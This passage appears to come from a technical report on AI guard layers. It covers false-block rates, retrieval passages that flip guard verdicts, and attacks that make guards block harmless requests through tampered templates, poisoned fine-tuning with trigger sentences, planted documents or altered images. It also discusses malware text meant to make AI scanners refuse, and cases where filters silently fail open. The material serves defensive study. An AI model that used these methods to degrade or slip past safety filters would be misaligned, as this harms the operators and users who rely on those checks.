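False-block rates can also vary widely within one subject. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. The same filter could therefore wrongly block many more requests on a service for professional chemists than on a general chatbot. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors without letting more attacks through.

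### Harmless documents that change verdicts

Many chatbots look up documents related to a question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the guard reads this longer prompt, its verdict can depend on text the user did not write.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with 6,795 harmful questions and five guards. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models, instructed to act as guards. Each guard judged every question first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages that a search program had selected. For the test of output checks, eight models wrote 54,179 answers, which the guards judged with and without the passages. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that changed. The passages were harmless, so a robust guard would have had a flip rate of zero.

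Input verdicts flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3 to 24% across the guards. On average, 72% of these flips turned a correct verdict into a miss. Output verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases, ranging from 5 to 15%. In a manual check of 150 output flips, 64% were changes for the worse.

The effect on harmless questions was mostly the opposite. Input verdicts flipped in about 14% of cases, but two thirds of those flips corrected false blocks and only a third created new ones. She and her colleagues suggest that encyclopaedic text pushes verdicts towards "safe", which would explain both results. A single passage was enough to cause many flips, and adding more made little difference. Even passages chosen at random changed verdicts.

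Two simple remedies helped only slightly. Having the larger GPT-oss model reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on input and 1.5 on output. Telling the guards to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate for several of them, but for four of the five input guards it also raised the share of flips that made the verdict worse.

The experiment used one collection of documents and guards from only two developers. Nobody in it was trying to change a verdict, so 10.9% is not the success rate of an attack. Someone who could choose the passages might change more verdicts. An operator can avoid part of the problem by having the guard check the question and the documents in separate calls. This adds delay, and it could miss harm that appears only when the two are read together.

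### Blocking other people's requests

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in October 2024) describes an attacker who gets a guard to block someone else's harmless requests, whereas the usual attack on a guard tries to get a harmful request through. This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unusable for its legitimate users.

In the main version, the attacker cannot tamper with the server but can alter a prompt template, the stored text that the victim's application adds to every request. The attacker might do this by exploiting a software flaw on the victim's machine or by persuading the victim to download a bad template. A short addition to the template then makes the guard block requests that would otherwise pass. The table shows how often this worked on harmless requests across several kinds of task. The ranges cover different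 positions of the added text within the request.

| Target | Attacker's access to the target | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Full access to its parameters | 83.5–98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 51.3–86.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 15.5–52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 12.0–15.5% |

Text that the researchers developed against Llama Guard 3 also worked on Llama Guard 2 in 65.8% of cases, but on GPT-4o in only 0.7%. The figures for GPT models count the models' own refusals, so they do not show how a separate guard in front of those models would perform.

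The researchers also corrupted models through fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. This attack requires access to the server or its training data. After fine-tuning on 20 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5% when the template contained a harmless-looking trigger sentence.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested two technical defences, one that randomly alters incoming text and one that adds protective text to it. Both made the attack less effective, but the guard then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. The researchers instead recommend ordinary protection against software flaws and phishing, and a manual check of the whole pipeline when many requests fail.

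An attacker who can change files on a victim's machine can usually do worse than get requests blocked. The researchers reply that blocking requests is harder to notice than shutting the application down. That may be true, but the threat is fairly narrow if it depends on that advantage.

Other attacks need no access to the victim's machine. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) made a retrieval system refuse a chosen question by planting one document in its database, although such documents were easy to detect. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) extended the idea to many questions at once. In one test, 785 planted texts targeted 4,232 questions and made up 0.015% of the collection. Both attacks targeted the whole question-answering system, so they are only indirect evidence about separate guards.

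Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, attacked guards that check images. Their attacker makes small changes to ordinary photographs and posts them online, where other people pick them up and use them in their own requests. Four guards wrongly blocked 70 to 86% of realistic requests that contained such an image. The attacker could also choose which violation the guard reported. In one test, Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled about 80% of the harmless images as violent crime. If a service suspends accounts automatically, users could lose access because of a false label like this.

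This attack requires the guard's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Images made for one guard triggered the others less than 4% of the time. A company that runs a popular open-weight guard unchanged is therefore the easiest target, because the attacker can download an exact copy. Compressing, blurring and smoothing the images only lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to between 61.4% and 71.2%.

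### False blocks outside the laboratory

Many false blocks happen without an attacker. *Azure OpenAI API* (dw-eastwind, 2026), a developer's June 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a system that quotes prices for industrial safety equipment. A customer asked for a gas-detection tube, which measures low concentrations of gas in workplaces, and the provider's filter blocked the request after flagging one category, related to physical harm, at medium severity. The developer suspected that the product's name contained a chemical term. Nobody has confirmed the account, but the error is plausible because a short order gives a filter little context.

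An attacker can cause false blocks without necessarily intending to. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' guards blocked the requests because the records contained the attacker's commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the staff then used an open-weight model on the company's own servers. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. But the company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

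Some malware authors provoke a false block on purpose. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes a malicious file with text near the top that is meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read further. If the false block stops the scanner there, it misses the malware below. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) notes that ordinary methods of detecting malware still work against this tactic. It is dangerous mainly for systems that rely on a language model as the first check, or that treat a refusal as a clean result.

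One false block can also lead to more. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that caused a refusal, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals continue. It also published a phrase that triggers a refusal, so that developers could test how their applications handle one. Frichette pointed out on the security site Hacking the Cloud that an outsider could exploit this phrase. If it appeared anywhere in the text the model read, it could block the conversation until someone reset it. The site now keeps the page only for historical interest.

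### One million requests a day

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a guard blocks are harmless, even if the guard is fairly accurate. Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A guard that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones would block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones each day.

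- Correct blocks: 100 × 95% = 95
- Missed requests: 100 − 95 = 5
- False blocks: 999,900 × 0.5% ≈ 5,000

Only 95 of about 5,095 blocks are correct, or 1.9%. In general, if *h* is the harmful share of traffic, *c* the share of harmful requests that the guard catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

share of blocks that are correct = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Tests rarely show this problem because they contain so many harmful prompts. In Young's test, where 65% of the prompts were harmful, about 94% of Qwen3Guard's blocks would have been correct. With the same error rates on this service, the guard would block 82 harmful requests a day and about 88,000 harmless ones. Real users may ask fewer borderline questions than a test contains, but most blocks would still be wrong unless the false-block rate were far lower.

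If a person took two minutes to check each block, the service would need about 21 full-time reviewers every day. Reviewers would find it hard to stay attentive, because releasing everything unread would be right 98% of the time. An outsider could double the queue and push the share of correct blocks below 1% by provoking another 5,000 false blocks a day.

A second automated check can shorten the queue. *SIRF* (2026) describes a company's system in which a second model rechecks traffic that a simpler one has flagged. The second model escalates the clearest violations, about 10% of flagged traffic, and releases about 20% of the first model's false alarms. Everything else stays under the original controls. The same release rate here would free 1,000 harmless requests a day and leave 4,000 blocked. The developers were reporting on their own system and gave no absolute numbers. A second check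 also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Letting users appeal a block takes less staff time than reviewing every block, because only some users will appeal. If 5% of wrongly blocked users appealed, staff would have about 250 appeals a day, plus any from the people behind the 95 correct blocks. But appeals reveal only false blocks, because someone whose harmful request got through has no reason to complain.

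Appeals matter most if a block leads to a penalty. If a single block led to suspension, about 53 harmless requests would get an account suspended for every harmful one that did. Waiting for a second block helps less than it seems to, because false blocks are not independent in practice. Someone who sells gas detectors will keep sending similar orders, and a blocked conversation may keep producing refusals. If the errors were independent, two false blocks in a row would happen only once in 40,000 pairs of requests.

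Many guards give each request a score and block it if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. The table compares three cases: the original threshold, a hypothetical higher threshold, and the original threshold on a service where harmful requests are 100 times as common.

| Setting | Harmful requests per million | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks correct |
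|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Higher threshold | 100 | 60% | 0.05% | 60 | 500 | 10.7% |
| Original, more harmful traffic | 10,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 65.7% |

The higher threshold prevents about 4,500 false blocks but misses 35 more harmful requests, or one more miss for every 129 false blocks it prevents. It is worth using only if a miss does less than 129 times as much harm as a false block. This may be true for rude language but is probably false for help with a biological weapon, so an operator should set a different threshold for each category of harm. The operator could also block only the requests with the highest scores and send those in the middle range to a slower check.

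The 95% catch rate applies to a fixed set of requests, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. But blocked attempts leave a record, and an operator who watches for repeated blocks may notice the attacker before an attempt succeeds.

### Whether a weak filter is worse than none

Critics of guards sometimes argue that an imperfect filter is worse than none, because operators trust it too much and neglect other protections. Operators might choose a model that refuses less, give an agent more powerful tools or stop reading logs.

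If a filter stops a share *s* of the harm and the operator's neglect multiplies the harm by *k*, the operator is worse off than without the filter when *k*(1 − *s*) is greater than 1. Neglect would have to multiply the harm by more than 20 if the filter stops 95% of it, but only by more than 1.5 if the filter stops a third. The argument is therefore much more plausible for weak filters than for strong ones.

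An operator can easily overestimate a filter. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted how many refusals came from the guard and how many from the model behind it. They could tell the two apart because the guard returns a fixed message when it blocks a request. The guard produced 41 to 45% of the refusals when harmful requests were sent as disguised text, and none when they were sent as pictures, which it could not read. Its share rose to 99% when the researchers gave it the undisguised request, which no guard in real use would have.

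When one model was tested with a text-only guard, 91 of 100 responses to harmful pictures were refusals, and all 91 came from the model rather than the guard. An operator who credited the guard might later switch to a model that refuses less, such as Pixtral-12B. On that model, attacks through pictures succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with a guard that could read images.

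These results also count against the argument. The guard that could read images stopped nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The text-only guards made almost no difference, so they would have caused harm only if someone had given up another protection because of them. The study did not observe what operators do when they install a guard.

False blocks can also make people trust a guard too little. The staff at Hugging Face moved their analysis to a model without the providers' filters. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may switch off safety mechanisms. In the example of one million requests, staff who saw 53 false blocks for every correct one would have little reason to trust a block.

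Operators might put too much trust in the requests that the guard allows. With the guard, about 5 in 995,000 allowed requests are harmful. Without it, 100 in a million would be, so almost every request would be harmless even with no guard. An operator who sees few incidents therefore can't tell from that alone whether the guard is working. To find out, the operator can run the same harmful test prompts with the guard on and off, in every format the service accepts, and count the guard's blocks separately from the model's refusals.

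## Single point of failure: what a shared filter does to availability

A guard can be a single point of failure: its outage can stop the service if it fails closed, or leave the service unprotected if it fails open. Lost service is easier to calculate than lost protection, so we start with the fail-closed case, in which every request has to wait for the guard's verdict.

### Downtime adds up

Availability is the share of time that a component works. If a request needs both a model and a guard, and the two fail independently, then

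availability of the service = availability of the model × availability of the guard.

If a service needs both the model and the guard, and each is available 99.9% of the time, the service is available about 99.8% of the time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so expected downtime rises from about 43 minutes with the model alone to about 86 minutes with the guard. The total is nearly the sum of the two downtimes because reliable components are rarely down at the same time. Adding an output filter from a second vendor, also at 99.9%, would bring the total to about 130 minutes.

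This total is lower when the guard and the model fail at the same time. A guard that was down only when the model was down would add no downtime. Some overlap is likely when one company runs both. For example, OpenAI reported errors in its moderation service and its chat interface at the same time on 5 March 2026, according to a copy of the notice on a status-tracking site (Pingoru, *API Error Rates*, 2026). A guard from the model's own provider may therefore add less downtime than an equally reliable one from another company.

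The usual protection against a failed component is a second copy. With two independent copies of the guard, each able to handle all the traffic, checking stops only when both are down. The chance of this at any moment is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million, which amounts to less than three seconds a month. The service's total downtime then falls back to about 43 minutes a month, nearly all of it caused by the model. However, another component has to detect the failure and redirect requests, and every request depends on that component too.

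Failures that hit both copies at once do far more harm than independent ones. If 10% of each copy's downtime came from shared causes, such as a bad configuration file, the service would have no guard for about 4.3 minutes a month, 100 times as long as with independent copies. A third copy would hardly help, because it would load the same file.

### Three outages of shared filters

Companies ran filters at very large scale long before anyone put one in front of a language model. Cloudflare, for example, runs a proxy network between websites and their visitors, with data centres in hundreds of cities. One filter in that proxy, Bot Management, is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a program. It closely resembles an AI guard layer because site owners use its scores to block traffic.

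The model uses a file that lists which traits of a request to consider. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change tactics quickly. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions in the database behind the file (Cloudflare, 2025). The database then returned duplicate entries, and the list grew from about 60 traits to more than 200. The proxy had a fixed limit of 200, so it crashed. Having machines in hundreds of cities did not help, because they all loaded the same file.

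Customers saw errors from 11:28 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's plan to prevent a repeat, *Code Orange* (2025), puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, which is shorter than this timeline implies. About 20% of websites use Cloudflare, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025), but the fault did not affect all of them. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis November 18 2025* (2025), based on outside monitoring, found that requests failed when the bot filter tried to evaluate them. dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT among the services that went down.

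The bad file caused an outage for customers on the newer version of the proxy. Customers on the older version saw no errors, but the filter gave every request a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, Cloudflare was adding protection against a serious flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. The proxy had to read more of each request, and engineers rolled out that change gradually. When they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, they turned the tool off with a kill switch that sends a setting to the whole network within seconds. Nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had been in the older proxy for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and hit customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic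 Cloudflare serves (Cloudflare, 2025).

The newer proxy, written in a different programming language, did not have this bug. In November the fault was in the newer proxy, and moving two internal services to the older one reduced the damage. In both outages, running two different programs gave Cloudflare some protection that extra copies of either one could not have.

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that companies install on each computer, so no traffic has to pass through a central server, but a bad update can still stop every machine that receives it. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules, one of which examined a 21st value when the program supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing value crashed Windows, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The software that checked rules before release was also written for 21 values.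 Earlier tests had missed the fault because their rules accepted anything as the 21st value.

Customers could stay one or two versions behind on the program itself, but they could not delay these rules. A hospital with an older version on its backup computers could therefore have lost both its main and backup computers, if both versions were recent enough to have the fault.

The bad update was live for 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Recovery took much longer because some computers kept crashing before they could download the corrected file. About 97% of Windows installations were back online after five days and 99% after ten. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, which also reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

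| Outage | Triggering change | Why redundancy failed | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Database permissions, which enlarged a bot-filter file | Every machine loaded the file | About 3 hours; full recovery after 5.6 hours | Most of the network's core traffic |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Kill switch for a testing tool | The setting reached every server within seconds | 25 minutes | 28% of web traffic served |
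| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | New detection rules | Customers could not hold the rules back | 78 minutes live; up to 10 days or more to recover | 8.5 million devices |

An operator who plans for 43 minutes of downtime a month would have used up more than four months' allowance in the three hours on 18 November. A computer that stayed unusable for five days after CrowdStrike's update used up nearly 14 years' worth. A guard's availability over a quiet year is therefore a poor guide to its exposure to such an outage.

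### Outages at AI providers

AI providers usually publish much less about why their services fail. The closest case to an outage caused by a safety component occurred on 29 July 2026, when OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) recorded about 85 minutes of elevated errors. In the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a developer posted a log showing this code with a message that the prompt may violate OpenAI's usage policy. OpenAI may therefore have been blocking harmless requests on a large scale, but its notice gives no cause, and a fault elsewhere could have produced the same code.

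Failures of OpenAI's Moderation API are easier to identify because it is a separate service that developers call to classify content. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025) records 90 minutes of errors on 6 June 2025. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records a much longer episode of about 36 hours on 1 and 2 November. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI eased another episode by adding capacity, according to Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026).

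An application that waited for a moderation verdict would have failed on some requests during these episodes, even if the model was working normally. The notices don't include the share of calls that failed. If it was only 2% during the 36 hours in November, the loss would equal about 44 minutes of complete outage, which is a full month's allowed downtime under a 99.9% availability target.

The Moderation API has also failed at the same time as DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI's *High error rate for Dall-e & Moderation API* (2024) reports 20 minutes of errors in both services on 20 December 2024, and its *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025) reports a second episode on 9 April. The image generator may have needed a moderation verdict to work, or both services may have depended on a third component, but OpenAI did not say which.

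None of these notices lists a safety component as the cause of a model outage. Some outages have unrelated causes. Anthropic attributed errors in two Claude models on 26 and 27 March 2026 to a networking problem, in a report that Pingoru (2026) reproduces. But many causes are unpublished, so the notices can't show how often filters take models down. Operators can get better evidence about their own systems by logging guard errors separately from model errors.

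### Switching between providers

A gateway adds a component that can fail, but it can also send requests to a second provider when the first is down. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) describes an outage of about 35 minutes on 4 February that affected Claude's app, API and coding tool at the same time. A company whose gateway could switch to another provider might have kept working.

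Suppose a company can use two independent providers, each available 99.9% of the time. At least one of them is then available 99.9999% of the time, but requests can reach either provider only while the gateway works.

| Arrangement | Availability | Expected downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, called directly | 99.90% | 43.2 minutes |
| Two providers behind a 99.9% gateway | 99.90% | 43.2 minutes |
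| Two providers behind a 99.99% gateway | 99.99% | 4.4 minutes |
| The same, with one separate filter at 99.9% | 99.89% | 47.6 minutes |
| The same, with two independent copies of the filter | 99.99% | 4.4 minutes |

The 99.9% gateway only matches the availability of a single provider called directly, while the 99.99% gateway removes about nine tenths of the downtime. In general, if each provider has availability *p*, the gateway improves on a direct call when its own availability is greater than 1/(2 − *p*). For providers at 99.9%, the gateway needs only slightly more, 99.9001%. Switching between providers helps more when they are less reliable. With two providers at 99.5%, even a 99.9% gateway would reduce downtime from 216 minutes to 44.

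This reply is a stronger argument for gateways than for filters, because a gateway can switch providers without filtering anything. In the table, adding one filter with 99.9% availability cancels the gain and leaves slightly more downtime than a direct call. An operator can recover the gain by running a second copy of the filter, but only if the two copies are independent.

The providers may not be independent either. The forum log shows that OpenAI's interface ran through Cloudflare in August 2025. If the second provider also relied on Cloudflare, an outage like the one in November could cut off both.

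Switching providers can also change how well the service is protected. The second provider may have different filters, and a detector that works inside one model cannot check requests sent to another. Operators also have to decide which errors should trigger a switch. Retrying every "invalid_prompt" error with another provider might have kept harmless requests going on 29 July, but on an ordinary day it would also send every request that OpenAI had blocked to a provider that might accept it.

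### Limiting a bad update

Both companies had released software more carefully than the rules and settings that control it. Cloudflare released new software to its own employees first and then to growing shares of its customers, but it sent settings everywhere at once. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but not its detection rules. AI guards have similar settings, such as word lists, thresholds and the instructions for a reasoning guard, and a mistake in any of them can block every request.

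Staged rollout means releasing a change to a small share of machines, watching for trouble, and then widening the release. CrowdStrike adopted it for detection rules after the outage. If it had sent the July update to 1% of the affected devices first and stopped when those failed, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

A staged rollout has to cover the file that the machines load. In November, Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. Every file then went to the whole network, which failed, recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, partly because of this pattern. If Cloudflare had staged the file, only the machines with the new version would have failed, which would have pointed to the cause.

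Staging an AI guard rule can reveal a large rise in false blocks, but it is much worse at revealing a small rise or missed harmful requests. Suppose the earlier service, with one million requests a day, applies a new rule to 1% of traffic for one hour, or about 417 requests. At the usual false-block rate of 0.5%, the guard would wrongly block about two of them. A rule that raised the rate to 5% would block about 21, which a monitor could easily notice, but a rise to 0.6% would be too small to detect. A rule that missed every harmful request would probably go unnoticed too, because the service receives only 100 harmful requests a day and the sample would usually contain none. The operator needs test prompts to catch this mistake.

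Staging also delays protection against new attacks, which is why both companies had sent out rules so quickly. Cloudflare now considers near-instant changes useful but "rarely necessary". This seems right for most guard updates, because traffic still waiting for the update keeps its existing protection, whereas a faulty rule sent everywhere can stop the whole service. An operator might reasonably skip some stages when attackers are already exploiting a serious gap.

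Reversing a change quickly limits the damage from mistakes that get through. In November, Cloudflare restored most traffic about six minutes after it had stopped producing new files and confirmed that an old one worked. Finding the cause had taken most of the three hours. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), its systems now reject a configuration they can't read and keep using the last good one. In November, this would have kept traffic flowing with a slightly outdated bot filter.

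A bad change can't be reversed if the broken component has to carry out the reversal, as on the computers that CrowdStrike's update kept crashing. Cloudflare's own security systems slowed its staff's access to repair tools, and some customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a service that was also down. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services and held a drill with more than 200 staff. An AI gateway has the same weakness if its administration page runs on the server that has failed. The December outage is another reason for drills, since the kill switch was itself a tool for quick reversal.

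Separate failure zones are groups of machines that serve different users and don't receive the same change at the same time. Cloudflare now divides the system that runs customers' programs into such zones and updates the zone for free customers first. With ten equal zones, a bad update that reaches only one affects a tenth of users. Zones alone don't reduce the average user's downtime from ordinary failures, because each zone can still fail as often as before. To reduce that downtime, the system must be able to move requests from a failed zone to the other nine, each of which needs room for about 11% more traffic.

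A company that runs its own guard can get much of this benefit with two groups of servers, each with enough capacity to carry all the traffic. It updates one group a day before the other. A company that uses a vendor's remote filter can do this only if the vendor lets customers choose when to adopt new rules, a control that CrowdStrike added after its outage.

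## Failing open and failing closed

The downtime figures above apply only if the guard fails closed. An operator can avoid that downtime by letting the guard fail open, but traffic then passes unchecked while the guard is down. Each vendor has chosen a default, which applies unless the operator changes it.

### Requests without a verdict

Several kinds of event can leave a gateway without a verdict:

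- *Outage.* The guard has crashed, or the gateway can't reach it.
- *Timeout.* The guard is working, but its verdict takes too long. LiteLLM waits 30 seconds by default for Gray Swan's filter. For Palo Alto Networks' filter the limit is 10 seconds, according to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*.
- *Exhausted quota.* The operator has used up the number of checks that the vendor allows.
- *Unreadable output.* The guard replies, but not with a verdict, as when two guards in Young's test answered some prompts instead of classifying them.
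- *Unsupported content.* A text filter receives a picture, or a document exceeds the filter's size limit.
- *Missing service or settings.* The provider handles the request in a region where the filter doesn't run, or the request names a filter configuration that doesn't exist.

Most outages end within hours, but a region without the filter stays unprotected for as long as the operator uses it. Anyone who can attach a picture can send content the filter doesn't support whenever they like. A guard may also return unreadable output on ordinary traffic. If it failed to classify one request in nine, as in Young's test, failing closed would block a ninth of the service's traffic and failing open would let a ninth through unchecked.

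### Vendors' defaults

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, fails open when its content filter is down or too slow. The request still completes, but without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. If a request names a filter policy that doesn't exist, however, the service returns an error, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

Google's Agent Platform, which runs Gemini models, also handles different faults differently. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the Model Armor filter and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error, or isn't available in the region. If Model Armor is available there but the operator's template (a saved set of filter settings) is not, the request fails. The platform also reports permission and quota errors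 when the operator has turned blocking on.

Model Armor's default behavior on failure varies by product. Google's Discovery Engine, a search and assistant service, rejects requests when Model Armor fails unless the operator chooses otherwise, according to Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*. LiteLLM's connector also fails closed by default, according to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*. TrueFoundry's gateway enforces Model Armor's verdicts by default but ignores its errors. Model Armor therefore fails closed by default in two of these four products, so an operator cannot infer the default in one from the default in another.

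Defaults also vary within one gateway. LiteLLM's connector for Palo Alto Networks fails closed by default, while its connector for Gray Swan fails open. Fiddler's guard, when run behind LiteLLM, has opposite defaults for when LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler and when a check inside Fiddler fails. OpenAI's Guardrails, a library that developers add to their own applications, continues by default when a check can't run, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*.

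| Guard | Default: request continues | Default: request stops |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI's filter | Filter down or late | Named policy doesn't exist |
| Model Armor in Google's Agent Platform | Filter unreachable, in error or absent from the region | Template missing from the region |
| Model Armor in Google's Discovery Engine | | Filter fails to process the request |
| Model Armor through LiteLLM | Picture attached | Filter error; document over 4 MB; file sent as a link |
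| Model Armor through TrueFoundry | Filter error | |
| Palo Alto Networks through LiteLLM | | Filter unavailable; configuration error |
| Gray Swan through LiteLLM | Filter error | |
| Fiddler through LiteLLM | Internal check fails | Fiddler unreachable |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Check fails to run | |

A guard layer can reasonably fail closed for some faults and open for others. A configuration mistake lasts until someone corrects it, and an error message on every request gets it corrected quickly. A vendor that values availability might therefore block requests when a setting is wrong but let them through during a short outage.

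Other mixtures of failing open and failing closed are harder to justify. With its fail-closed setting on, LiteLLM's connector to Model Armor blocks a Word document that is too large to scan but still passes pictures unscanned. The setting covers documents that the connector should have been able to scan, but not types of content that Model Armor can't scan this way. An operator might wrongly assume that the setting blocks everything that hasn't been scanned.

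A strict default can also lead operators to turn off more protection than they need to. LiteLLM blocks files that a request includes only as links, because it has no contents to send to the filter, yet Google's model platform recommends links. An operator who gets complaints about this could turn off the fail-closed setting, but LiteLLM would then also let requests through when the filter is down. A narrower LiteLLM setting exempts only the files whose contents it doesn't have.

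### Why a normal reply doesn't prove that a check ran

When Azure's filter doesn't run, the reply still has HTTP status code 200, which means success, and contains an ordinary answer, so a program that reads only the answer can't tell whether it was checked. The only sign that the filter didn't run is an error object in the `content_filter_results` field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft's sample reply for an answer that passed the filter contains no filter details.

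The results of OpenAI's Guardrails library are similarly ambiguous. A check that finds a violation sets a value called `tripwire_triggered` to true. By default, the value is false both when the check finds nothing and when it can't run, for example because its settings name an invalid model. A developer who misspells the model's name could run an application for months without noticing that the check doesn't work.

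Microsoft advises developers to look for the error object. An application that withholds every answer with that error makes the output check fail closed instead of open. It can't do the same for the input check, because the model has already read the prompt by the time the reply arrives. If the provider runs tools for the model, the model may also have acted on the prompt.

An operator can make gaps visible by logging missing verdicts separately from allow and block. LiteLLM's monitoring mode for Model Armor records `guardrail_failed_to_respond` separately from a pass. On Google's Agent Platform, an operator has to enable Cloud Logging to see the filter's results.

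Operators can also set a rule that blocks a harmless test phrase, then send the guard that phrase every minute. If a normal answer comes back, the guard isn't working. This detects an outage within about a minute but doesn't prove that the guard checked any particular customer's request.

### Streamed answers

Streaming can show users text a few seconds before the guard checks it, even when the guard works normally. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, checks streamed answers in chunks of 200 tokens (about 150 English words), rereading the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk for context. When an operator turns on streaming with output checks, the toolkit by default sends each chunk to the user before checking it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. If the check finds a violation, the stream stops with an error, but the user already has the chunk.

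Smaller chunks expose less text but need more checks. A 1,000-token answer takes five checks with 200-token chunks and 20 with 50-token chunks. Each check also reads less text, so it may miss harm that is spread over a long passage. Instead of using smaller chunks, the operator can have the toolkit hold each chunk until its check has finished.

Microsoft and Amazon hold text back by default and offer immediate delivery as an option. With Microsoft's option, the filter's signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the violation, and Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends that the application redact text already on the screen. Text that the filter flags late as copyrighted may fall outside Microsoft's copyright commitment to customers. Amazon's option blocks only the chunks that follow a violation and can't mask sensitive information, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response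 behavior to filter content*.

OpenAI's library checks a complete answer before showing it unless the developer turns on streaming. With streaming on, the output checks run while the user reads. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends this only for low-risk applications where speed matters. The Portkey gateway delivers the whole stream and then sends the verdict as an extra chunk, so the application has to decide what to do about text it has already received. The Bifrost gateway holds the complete answer until Model Armor has evaluated it.

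The value of a late check depends on how much text it takes to do harm. A card number is 16 digits, so a user could copy it from the first chunk before the check finished. A long set of dangerous instructions may be of little use if the stream stops after the first paragraph. Agents need the most caution, because a program can run a command as soon as it arrives, and redacting the text afterwards won't undo it. Holding the answer until it is complete also lets the guard check the whole command instead of part of it.

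### Saltzer and Schroeder's principle

The classic argument for failing closed comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under fail-safe defaults, one of the paper's eight design principles for secure systems, a system should deny access unless it has a reason to permit it.

Their argument rests on how people discover mistakes. If a system grants access only to those on a list, a mistake usually shuts out someone who should have access, and that person complains. If the system instead lists whom to exclude, a mistake usually lets in someone who should be kept out, and the mistake may go unnoticed in normal use.

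The principle implies that a guard should not treat a missing verdict as permission. Failing closed also makes faults easier to discover, because users report the outage within minutes, whereas nobody complains when a guard fails open because of a misspelt model name.

The principle fits the filter's own verdicts less well. A learned filter allows any request it finds no reason to block, an arrangement Saltzer and Schroeder advised against. Failing closed blocks requests when the filter returns no verdict, but it doesn't reduce the number of wrong verdicts.

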